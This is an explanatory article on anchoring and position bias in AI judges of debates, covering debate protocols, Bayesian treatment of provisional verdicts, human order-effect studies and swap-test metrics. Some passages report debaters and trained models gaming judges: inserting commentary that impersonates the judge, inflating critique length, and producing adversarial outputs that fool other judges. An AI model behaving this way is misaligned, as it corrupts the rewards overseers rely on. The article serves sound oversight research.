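# Anchoring and Impartiality in AI Judges of Debates

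## What does an AI judge do in a debate, and what counts as bias in its verdict?

In AI safety research, debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two models, called debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may know less than either of them, reads the arguments and decides who is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, with a human judge, for questions too hard for a person to check unaided. Later experiments have often used an AI judge instead, because human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect and training needs a great many of them. An AI judge is a language model that reads answers or arguments and returns a verdict or a score.

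Debate is one approach to what researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. In a debate, the strong systems do most of the checking because each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. But a debater wins only by convincing the judge, so if something besides the merits affects the verdict, such as the length of a speech or a score from an earlier evaluation, training rewards that too.

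### One debate, step by step

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates on questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each question came with two candidate answers, the correct one and the best wrong one, and the experimenters assigned one to each debater. Both debaters could read the story, which typically ran to about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the judge could not.

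The debate then ran for three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, so each could respond only to arguments from earlier rounds. They could reason first on a scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge saw. A quotation tool marked a passage as verified if it appeared in the story, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotes. After the third round, the judge read the whole transcript, 900 words at most, and picked an answer.

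AI judges got 76% of the questions right when they read a debate, compared with 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers, which is about chance. Human judges went from 60% without a debate to 88% with one.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, a protocol that Michael and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A single model argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding whether to believe it. Khan and colleagues ran every question twice, with the consultant defending the right answer once and the wrong answer once, so a judge that always believed the consultant would score 50%. Their AI judges scored 54%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

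### What the verdict looks like and where it goes

The judge in that experiment returned only a choice. A judge can also return a score, say from 1 to 10, as is common in automated grading. Alternatively, the experimenter can skip the written answer and read a probability from the model. A language model computes a probability for every token it might write next, so the experimenter can compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the point where the verdict is due. If the model gives 0.60 to A, 0.20 to B and the rest to other tokens, its probability for A, counting only the two answers, is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

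The judge in Irving and colleagues' experiment was a small image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of a handwritten digit. The winner was the debater whose claimed digit had the higher logit, the raw score that a network computes before converting scores to probabilities. Repeated sampling also gives a graded verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge decided each debate eight times, and each side's score was its share of the votes. If one side won six of the eight votes, it received 0.75 and the other side received 0.25.

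The form of the verdict affects whether bias is visible. If a judge's probability for the right answer drops from 0.90 to 0.60, it still chooses the same answer, so the shift shows up only in the probability.

In training, the verdict becomes the debater's reward, and the training algorithm makes speeches that earned a high reward more likely. In evaluation, the experimenter adds up the verdicts. Khan and colleagues define a debater's win rate as the share of debated questions on which the judge picks that debater's answer. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, they have the debaters swap answers and average the win rates from both assignments. They define judge accuracy as the share of correct verdicts when two copies of the same model debate each other. Only accuracy requires the true answers to compute, and a debater can raise its win rate while the judge's accuracy falls.

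Some wrong verdicts do more harm than others when they are used as rewards. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning gets rewarded, whereas rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward the model should have received.

### The premise, and what it asks of the judge

Debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrate it with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, not every consideration for and against each place. But if both debaters are strong, each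 has picked the line most damaging to the other, so a side that survives probably deserves to win.

They back this with a result from complexity theory. Write *H* for the judge, a simple procedure that outputs yes or no. A debate then answers questions of the form

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)$$

meaning that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, after which the judge says yes. With best play on both sides, a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number. If she is lying, her count must be wrong for the lower or the upper half of the range, and Bob names the half. They keep halving until one number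 remains, and the judge checks whether that number is prime.

The judge here does only a little arithmetic and one easy check, but the whole proof depends on the judge getting that check right. If the judge has a mistaken conviction about the last number, Alice can steer the debate towards it and win with a false count. Irving and colleagues do not claim that people or trained models meet this standard, and they call their premise an empirical matter for each setting. One of their worries is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge accepts, Bob may be unable to dislodge it. Irving and colleagues also want the judge to treat one exposed flaw as decisive, but they concede that a judge may be tempted to stick with an emotionally convincing point after the same debater's weaker point has been refuted.

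In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argue that debate can make a human judge's verdicts better or worse. A judge who gives up biases when someone points them out may reach better verdicts than they could alone, while a judge who welcomes anything that flatters their biases reaches worse ones, because the debaters learn to supply it. This suggests a threshold of ability above which debate helps and below which it harms, though Irving and Askell say the threshold is only an intuition. They also describe an informal debate on theoretical computer science in which the lay judge picked the lying debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, who could not tell what the judge was thinking, never corrected the mistake.

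The premise can also fail when the judge has few flaws. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses obfuscated arguments, which are so tangled that the honest debater can only guess which step is false, so the judge has nothing specific to check.

Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and that this advantage grew as the debaters got better at persuading. Their judges could not read the story, so debate helped partly by giving them access to the relevant passages. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges, mostly weaker than the debaters, on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but where debaters and judge had the same information, it gave little or no advantage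 over letting the judge answer alone. They prompted their models to debate but did not train them.

Two studies from 2026 go further. Elasky and colleagues let the judge see everything, on code and logic puzzles, and had a critic agree or disagree with a proposed solution. Debate improved the verdicts over consultancy in three of five pairings of debaters and judge, mostly because the judge stopped endorsing wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Five pairings is a small basis for a rule, as they acknowledge, but the results make the idea of a threshold more specific. They suggest that the judge has to do some verifying of its own for debate to help. The other study, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, did train the debaters,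 and its results bear directly on bias.

### Three settings that supply the evidence

Researchers have studied AI judges in three arrangements, one of which is the debate before a judge described so far. The name "debate" also covers methods in which several models take turns discussing a question and then vote. In debate among judges, the models in such a discussion are themselves judges, and each revises its own verdict on the same item. No judge has to defend an assigned side, and each is influenced mainly by what the other judges have already concluded.

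The remaining arrangement is automated grading, where a judge scores a single answer or compares two, and no opponent speaks. This is by far the most common use of AI judges, and most direct experiments on their biases come from it. Elasky and colleagues place it at the bottom of a ladder of protocols, where the judge sees a problem and a proposed answer. In consultancy, the judge also reads a defense by the answer's author, and debate adds an independent critic.

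If an AI judge favours impressive formatting when grading text, it is unlikely to stop doing so in a debate, because the same sort of model is doing the same sort of reading. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that their judges leaned towards one answer position more in debate than under the other protocols. An opponent can tell the judge that a citation is fake or that a long passage is padding, which should weaken the cue, but it can also learn to use the cue itself. A grading experiment can therefore show that a weakness exists, but it is much less informative about how large that weakness is in a debate.

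### Bias and random error

A judge can be wrong without being biased. Suppose two judges each decide 1,000 debates and get 200 wrong, so both are 80% accurate. The first errs at random, with a one-in-five chance of naming the wrong side whatever the speeches look like. The second is biased toward length. It picks the longer speech whenever one is clearly longer and otherwise decides correctly. One speech is clearly longer in 400 of its debates, and in half of those the longer speech defends the wrong answer, which accounts for all 200 errors.

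Training the debaters to win affects the two judges' accuracy differently. With the random judge, a debater with the wrong answer wins 20% of the time no matter how it writes, so the reward is noisy but still favours the truth on average. If the judge's errors are independent from one reading to the next, a majority vote over nine readings cuts the error rate from 20% to about 2%. With the length-favouring judge, the same debater can learn to win by writing more. If it always writes clearly more than its opponent, it wins all 1,000 debates and the judge's accuracy falls from 80% to zero. Nine readings don't help, because the judge favours the longer argument every time. A word limit that both sides fill would remove the difference in length, and this particular judge would then be right every time.

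Real judges make both kinds of error, and repeated readings by one model are never fully independent, but the contrast shows up in Irving and colleagues' experiment with digits. When the judge saw six pixels chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time and its mistakes were scattered fairly widely over the digits. When an honest and a lying debater chose the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%, and the lies that still succeeded clustered on 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. The debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Debate removed most of the errors, but a liar could deliberately produce many of those that remained.

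Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as a fixed judge. When the judge graded each solution alone, the model learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, and was doing so in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy reached 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model whose reward came from the true answers. In preliminary runs without a word limit, however, the judge favoured length, and the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic too little room to explain a subtle error.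 The researchers think such training will probably produce debaters that exploit the judge unless something restrains them. These experiments all used mathematics, where it is comparatively easy to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

A model that learns to exploit one judge may also be able to exploit others. In a grading experiment, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against a judge that reasons before scoring learned to write adversarial outputs. These outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark with its own AI judge.

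A cue is anything the judge sees that has no bearing on the merits, such as length. Bias is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by a cue. The benchmarks in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), all for grading, cover position, length, reports of what the majority thinks, a positive or confident tone, invented citations and professional formatting. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured biases in five judge models and found that style bias, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose, was much stronger than position bias. Human judges are biased too, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that they favour whoever speaks first.

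Not every such preference is a bias. A longer speech may win because it contains more evidence, rather than because of its length. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to keep the arguments the same and change only the cue, for instance by showing the judge the same pair twice with the order of the sides reversed. Bias is harder to identify when the cue is an earlier verdict or score, because that may itself be useful evidence. A judge that takes it into account is not automatically biased, and the effect counts as anchoring only when it shifts the later judgement further than that evidence warrants.

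## When is holding to an earlier judgement reasonable, and when is it anchoring?

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) uses "anchoring" for estimates that stay too close to the value they started from. For AI judges, the anchor is an earlier value, label or verdict that the judge can see when making a later judgement. The judge is anchored only if this influences it more than is justified by the evidence the anchor provides. A judge that favours the same side from the opening round to the end may therefore have done nothing wrong, and calling its verdict anchored requires at least a rough estimate of how strong the anchor was as evidence.

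### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard account in probability theory of how evidence should change a belief, supplies a way to work this out. For two answers A and B and some evidence *E*, it says

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

The left side is the odds on A after the evidence, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how much more probable the evidence would be if A were right than if B were.

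Suppose a judge starts a debate at even odds. Round one favours A by 3 to 1, so the judge states a provisional verdict of "A". Round two then favours B by 4 to 1.

| Step | Likelihood ratio (A to B) | Odds (A to B) | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Round one | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Round two | 1 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Own provisional "A" added as evidence | 2 to 1 | 6 to 4 | 60% |

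B should win narrowly, at 57% to 43%. But if the judge also counts its own provisional "A" as new evidence favoring A by 2 to 1, A wins at 60% to 40%.

Treating the provisional verdict as new evidence counts round one twice, because the judge said "A" on the basis of round one's arguments and the odds already include them. Given those arguments, the judge would have said "A" whether or not A was true, so the verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1, and multiplying the odds by it leaves them unchanged.

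A final figure of 60% can be correct. If round two had favoured B by only 2 to 1, a sound judge would also have ended at 60% and would have been right to stay with A. Double counting also doesn't always change the winner. If round two had favoured B by 10 to 1, B would win under both the correct figure for A (23%) and the anchored one (37.5%). A judge can also err in the opposite direction. One that ignored round one would put A at 20%, which picks the right winner with far too much confidence.

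Nobody can assign an exact likelihood ratio to a speech in a real debate. An experimenter can, however, compare the same judge's final verdicts on the same transcript with and without the provisional verdict in view. If the odds on A average 3 to 4 without it and 6 to 4 with it, the judge is treating the provisional verdict as 2 to 1 evidence for A, when it should count for nothing.

### How much weight does an earlier judgement deserve?

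In the example, the judge can still read the evidence behind its own verdict, so it should work out its answer again from the arguments. If it can no longer read round one, it may start from its earlier 75%, which summarises the missing evidence, but it should use that figure only once.

Bayes' rule assumes a judge that reads evidence perfectly, but real judges misread. An earlier reading can therefore add information, as an extra vote can in a majority vote, but only if the two readings contain different mistakes. A second reading made with the earlier verdict in view is hardly independent of the first.

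Another evaluator's informed verdict can deserve a lot of weight. Suppose a separate evaluator has checked the question against sources the judge never saw, and is right 80% of the time whichever answer is correct. If it says "A", the judge should multiply its odds for A by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. A judge whose odds for A were 3 to 4 after the debate should move to 12 to 4, which is 75%. From outside, this looks just like the anchored judge, who also switched to A after seeing an earlier "A", but here the evaluator had evidence the judge lacked. If the evaluator had only read the same transcript, its verdict would mostly repeat what the judge already had. If it were also a copy of the same model, its verdict might barely change the odds.

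Deferring to a good evaluator makes a judge's verdict less independent, even when the verdict becomes more accurate. If three judges adopt one evaluator's verdict and somebody counts four votes, that person has counted one opinion four times. A sound judge therefore reaches its own view first, then gives the evaluator's verdict the weight that the evaluator's record and separate information justify. If the judge's verdict is meant to be an independent check, the judge should disregard the evaluator's.

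A random value presented as a verdict is a harder case. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, put randomly chosen prior scores into grading prompts without telling the judges that the scores were random. Such a score is no evidence, so any pull towards it counts as anchoring under the definition above. But a judge that believes the prompt is not obviously unreasonable in giving the score some weight. A verdict can be distorted even when the judge's error is excusable, and for training the distortion matters more. A sound judge can partly protect itself by giving an unexplained score less weight than anything it can check for itself, and it should ignore a score that it knows is random.

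An opening argument can have a similar effect without giving a verdict, by settling what the debate seems to be about. In the holiday debate from the previous section, a judge who accepts at the start that the question is about warmth will find Alaska hard to defend. Wording alone can have this effect on people. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe a later experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which participants overwhelmingly preferred a policy described as saving 200 of 600 lives to an identical one described as letting 400 die.

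When pieces of evidence are independent, a sound judge would reach the same verdict in whatever order it heard them, because likelihood ratios of 3 to 1 and 1 to 4 give the same product in either order. Arguments in a debate are seldom independent, though. If Alice shows in round one that Bob invented a quotation, the judge has a good reason to trust his quotations less in round two. It is then correct to read later speeches in the light of earlier ones, and the likelihood ratio for round two has to take round one into account. The judge should ask whether an opening gave a reason that would still hold if the other side had spoken first. Evidence that Bob invented a quotation is such a reason, while a flattering description of one's own answer isn't.

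### Arbitrary numbers and unfinished sums

The best-known evidence that people fall short of this standard comes from Tversky and Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune to produce a number between 0 and 100, then asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 in the group that saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Because participants had watched the wheel spin, they had no reason to think the number was relevant. This makes the experiment a purer case of anchoring than one in which a random score is presented as real.

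People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, while the correct answer is 40,320. They suggested that students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards, but not nearly far enough. This kind of anchor is closer to a provisional verdict than the wheel is, because the person reached it from part of the evidence.

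Another of their experiments suggests that a judge may have an anchor before anyone has given a verdict. For 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group named either a value they thought the true figure had only a 10% chance of falling below, or one it had only a 10% chance of exceeding. A second group saw the median values and gave the odds that each was too high. Without any bias, their odds should have been about 9 to 1, but the median answer was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that these people started from even odds, or from the value in the question, and adjusted too little. A debate judge that starts at 50–50 could likewise stay too close to it, which would look like caution rather than favouritism.

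Kapetanovic and colleagues, summarising earlier work on people, write that anchoring and framing effects also appear in courtroom sentencing, negotiation, financial markets and property valuation, and that they persist despite expertise, awareness and incentives. The effect therefore isn't limited to students guessing at trivia, though seeing a number on a wheel is still very different from hearing two sides argue over evidence.

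### Judging step by step or at the end

Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, model how people revise beliefs when evidence arrives in sequence. In their model, a person who states a belief after each item takes the current belief as an anchor and adjusts it. They call any current belief an "anchor", whether or not it is biased. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the model predicts the same disconfirming evidence will lower a strong belief more than a weak one, while confirming evidence will raise a weak belief more.

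As a result, the order of the evidence can change the final belief. Suppose a disconfirming item halves the current belief and a confirming item halves its distance from certainty. If the belief starts at 50%, a confirming item followed by a disconfirming one takes it to 75% and then to 37.5%. In the reverse order, it goes to 25% and then to 62.5%. The later item has more influence in both cases, which psychologists call a recency effect. When the earlier item has more influence, they call it a primacy effect.

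*Sometimes it does hurt to ask* (White, Pothos and Busemeyer, 2014) cites Hogarth and Einhorn's count of earlier studies, which shows the same split. All 16 studies that asked for a judgement at every step found recency, while 19 of the 27 that asked for one judgement at the end found primacy. If AI judges behaved like these people, asking for a verdict after every round would help the last speaker rather than tie the judge to its first answer.

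Later tests mostly support the model, with exceptions. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel ran four experiments with auditors in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*. Order made no difference when all the evidence pointed the same way. In both experiments with mixed evidence, order affected auditors who judged step by step, but it affected those who judged at the end in only one. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency effects with conflicting evidence, and larger ones when the items were further apart in value. Training designed to help people understand the task did not remove these effects.

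Mock trials come closest to debate because they have two opposing sides. In Qiao and Lagnado's *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), 159 people read a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Some gave a judgement after every piece and others only after each set of four. Those who judged piece by piece gave an average final probability of guilt of 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and their verdicts shifted as well. Those who judged set by set showed no significant effect of order, even though they had stated a provisional judgement halfway through. Hogarth and Einhorn had expected later evidence to have more influence in complex tasks like this one, whichever way people gave their judgements, because people find it hard to hold many items in memory and so update as they go.

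In a second study, with 93 people in the analysis, participants judged the first set piece by piece and the second set all at once. The order effect disappeared. Committing to four early judgements did not noticeably make them favour the side they had heard first.

Qiao and Lagnado also asked everyone how likely each piece or set of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if not. They used these answers to calculate the probability of guilt that Bayes' rule implied for each person, and compared it with the probability that person gave. The piece-by-piece group's answers differed from these predictions overall, but not significantly at any single step. If this group was roughly following Bayes' rule, the order probably affected how strong they thought each piece was, because multiplying the same strengths in a different order gives the same result. A judge can therefore combine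 evidence correctly and still be biased if the order affects how strong it thinks each piece is. The set-by-set group departed from Bayes' rule in a direction that anchoring would not predict. When the defence came last, they put the probability of guilt at 50%, although their assessments of the evidence implied 63%.

### Does a tentative verdict change the next judgement?

Carlson and Russo (2001) tested whether jurors who are leaning towards one side see new evidence as more favourable to that side than it is. According to Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions*, they gave 126 students background facts, opening arguments and witness affidavits from a mock civil case in their first experiment, and another 122 students received a similar packet. The students' tentative leanings biased how they viewed new evidence.

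In the worked example, this bias would lead to the same wrong verdict as double counting, but in a different way. A judge leaning 3 to 1 towards A might read the second round as favouring B by only 2 to 1, when it really favours B by 4 to 1. It would then correctly multiply 3 to 1 by 1 to 2 and end at 60% for A. Telling this judge not to count its provisional verdict as evidence would not help, because it never did. In a press release on Newswise, Carlson and Russo advise putting off any overall judgement for as long as possible. The release also mentions unpublished evidence that people can avoid or greatly reduce the bias once they know about it. This is more hopeful than what Kapetanovic and colleagues say about anchoring in general, though unpublished evidence deserves little weight.

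If an AI judge's early leaning does harm only when the judge states it, an experimenter can avoid the harm by not asking for provisional verdicts. White and colleagues tested the effect of stating a judgement by showing students pairs of adverts, one with a pleasant image and one with an unpleasant image. The students always rated how the second advert made them feel, but rated the first only on some trials. The order within a pair stayed the same. Stating the first rating pushed the second away from it. In an experiment with 20 students and a nine-point scale, an unpleasant advert after a pleasant one scored 3.81 when students had rated the first advert and 4.36 when they had not. A pleasant advert after an unpleasant one scored 6.63 when they had rated the first and 5.60 when they had not. Two other experiments, with 54 and 41 students, found the same pattern.

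The last experiment also tested for ordinary anchoring. The researchers showed 21 of the students a random rating of the first advert and said it came from another participant. This rating had almost no correlation with the students' ratings of the second advert. With so few people, this is weak evidence against anchoring. The students were also judging a different advert from the one the rating was for, whereas a provisional verdict in a debate concerns the same question as the final one. White and colleagues point out that anchors work reliably only when they are relevant to the judgement being made. Their experiments therefore don't contradict Carlson and Russo's, but they do show that stating a judgement can itself push a later judgement away from it.

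It may also matter whether the earlier impression was good or bad. In *Dwelling on the Bad*, Burns, Pothos and White reanalysed three published studies, ran two new experiments, and found that negative items affected judgements of later positive items more than positive items affected judgements of later negative ones. If debates work the same way, an early attack on an answer would weaken a later defence more than an early defence would weaken a later attack.

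### Why the human results may not hold for language models

The findings on human judges conflict, so they don't show which effect to expect in an AI judge. A judge that gives a verdict after every round might cling to the side it already favours, as Carlson and Russo's jurors did, or swing towards whoever spoke last, as Qiao and Lagnado's did. The human judges of AI debates mentioned earlier instead favour whoever speaks first.

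The causes that psychologists propose may also be absent in a language model. Tversky and Kahneman's students had five seconds for their multiplication, and Hogarth and Einhorn attributed recency in complex tasks to limited memory. A model judging a short debate has the whole transcript available when it writes its verdict. But it has learned from human writing and may have picked up human habits of judgement. A provisional verdict can also affect what the model writes next, because it becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next words. This can happen even if nothing in the model resembles a person's reluctance to change their mind.

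Even when people and models share a bias, its size can differ greatly. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite an experiment on moral decisions by Cheung and colleagues, in which a change of framing shifted language models' responses by 45% and people's by 5%. Models also differ from one another, and one of the eight that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested showed no clear response to the earlier scores. A test of an AI judge must therefore be able to detect shifts both towards and away from the earlier verdict, and a result for one model cannot be assumed to hold for others.

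## How is the impartiality of an AI judge tested?

To test whether an AI judge is impartial, an experimenter has it judge the same item twice, changing one cue, such as the order of the speeches, but not the merits. An impartial judge has no reason to change its verdict, so if the verdict changes, either the cue or chance is responsible. It is difficult to rule out chance and to make sure that the merits stayed the same.

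The usual summary is the consistency rate, the share of items on which the judge gives the same verdict both times. If $v_i$ is the verdict on item $i$ before the change and $v_i'$ is the verdict after it, then for $N$ items

$$\text{consistency rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[v_i=v_i']$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they don't. The experimenter has to record which debater won, not which position won. Otherwise a judge that always picked the first speaker would look perfectly consistent.

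### The swap test

The order of the speeches is the easiest cue to change, because swapping two speeches doesn't alter their wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of automated grading, reported how often judges gave consistent results after a swap and how often they favoured the first or second position.

Suppose a judge decides 200 debates, each in both orders, which makes 400 verdicts.

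| Result over the two orders | Debates | Verdicts for the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| The same debater wins both times | 150 | 150 |
| The first speaker wins both times | 40 | 80 |
| The second speaker wins both times | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 230 |

The consistency rate is 150 / 200, or 75%. First speakers win 57.5% of the verdicts (230 of 400) and second speakers win 42.5%, so speaking first gives an advantage of 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 10 flips that favor the second speaker from the 40 that favor the first gives the same figure: (40 − 10) / 200 = 15%. The consistency rate alone doesn't measure this advantage. If the 50 flips had split evenly, the rate would still be 75%, but speaking first would give no advantage on average.

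Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (a different paper from Soumik's), therefore report two numbers. Position consistency is the consistency rate when only the order changes. Preference fairness describes the direction of the flips, on a scale from −1 (the judge always picks the first position) to 1 (it always picks a later one). Let *p* be the number of pairs in which the judge leaned towards the first position and *r* the number in which it leaned towards the second. The raw score weights each count by its share of all the flips:

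$$r\cdot\frac{r}{r+p}-p\cdot\frac{p}{r+p}=\frac{r^2-p^2}{r+p}=r-p$$

The weights therefore cancel out for pairs. Dividing the difference in flips by the most extreme possible result, 200 flips in one direction, gives (10 − 40) / 200 = −0.15 for the judge in the example. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) instead measures how far the first position's win rate is from one half, which is 0.075 for the same judge. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which measure each one uses, since −0.15 and 0.075 describe the same bias here.

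When a judge returns a score or probability, the experimenter can measure how much that number changes when the order is switched. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) uses both the average absolute difference and the average squared difference between the two orders. Two shifts of 0.1 have the same average absolute difference as one shift of 0.2 and one of zero, but the average squared difference is twice as high for the second pair. The squared measure is therefore more sensitive to judges that are usually steady but occasionally shift a lot.

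Swapping the order of speeches takes more care in a debate than swapping answers does in grading. In Khan and colleagues' debates, both debaters wrote at the same time, so an experimenter could put either speech first within a round. If debaters take turns, Bob's speech may answer Alice's, and putting it first would show the judge a reply to something it has not yet read. Rerunning the debate with Bob opening avoids this, but both debaters will write different speeches, so the merits of their arguments are no longer held fixed. Such reruns can estimate the overall effect of speaking order, including any fair advantage from replying second, but they cannot isolate the judge's bias.

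### Separating bias from chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a judge may change its verdict even when the prompt is the same. Suppose a judge picks Alice 86% of the time in a given debate, whoever speaks first. The probability that two of its verdicts differ is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%. A judge this inconsistent on every debate would score about 76% on a swap test, almost the same as the judge in the table, even though speaking order had no effect on its verdicts.

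The experimenter therefore needs to know how often verdicts change when the judge reads the same debate twice in the same order. If that happens in 30 of the 200 debates, the experimenter should compare a consistency rate of 75% with 85% rather than 100%. Order then accounts for roughly 10 points of inconsistency. This subtraction is approximate because a random change can cancel one that order would have caused.

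Direction helps too. Random changes favour the first and second speaker equally often, so a split of 40 to 10 would be very unlikely by chance. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired verdicts, makes this precise. With *b* flips one way and *c* the other, it computes

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A split of 40 to 10 gives a result of 16.8, while chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A split of 28 to 22 would give 0.5, which is no evidence of position bias.

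Shi and colleagues also measured repetition stability, the average share of repeated runs of the same prompt that give the most common choice. They considered high stability necessary for interpreting their other two measures. They ran each prompt three times at temperature 1, a setting that leaves the model's word choice fairly random. The more capable judges generally scored above 0.85, so chance explains only a small part of the position bias found in those judges.

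Other judges are less consistent. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict for that task. The rate varied widely between tasks, with a median of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and a maximum of 56% on a reasoning task. At temperature 0, which should remove nearly all the randomness, the averages fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan suspects that the remaining variation comes from small numerical differences in how the provider runs the models. But the study also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the changes may come from position bias. Measuring the randomness alone would require keeping the order fixed.

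### What swap tests have found

Shi and colleagues found large differences in position consistency among 15 judges released by 2024. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for chat assistants, GPT-4 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet each scored 82%, compared with 62% for Gemini-1.5-pro. On DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, Claude-3-Haiku scored 23%. Its preference fairness of 0.75 means that nearly all its flips favoured the second answer.

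The direction of the bias also varied between benchmarks. Claude-3.5-Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench, at 0.01, but leaned towards the second answer on DevBench, at 0.22. GPT-4 went from 0.02 to −0.13, a lean towards the first answer. An experimenter therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one kind of question and simply subtract it from the results on another. Pooling different kinds of questions can also make opposite biases cancel, so that a biased judge appears neutral.

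Shi and colleagues conclude that judges are more consistent when one answer is clearly better. This is plausible, but some of the relationship comes from how they measure the quality gap. They estimate the gap from the judge's own verdicts and count an inconsistent pair of verdicts as a tie, so a judge that is often inconsistent on two models' answers will make those models look similar in quality. Independent quality ratings would test the conclusion better.

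Small models can be less consistent than random guessing. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of 1,120 sampled answer pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%. Random guessing would produce 50%, or about 67% if ties were allowed, so the Llama model must have been responding to position.

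Norman and colleagues tested more recent models in March and April 2026. They ran 21 judges on MT-Bench in both orders, with these results among others:

| Judge | Released | Distance of the first position's win rate from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 8.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 9.4 points |
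| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 19.2 points |

Newer models were generally less biased, but GPT-5.4 was more biased than GPT-4o, a 2024 model whose bias was 4.5 points. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, so these judges might do better in normal use.

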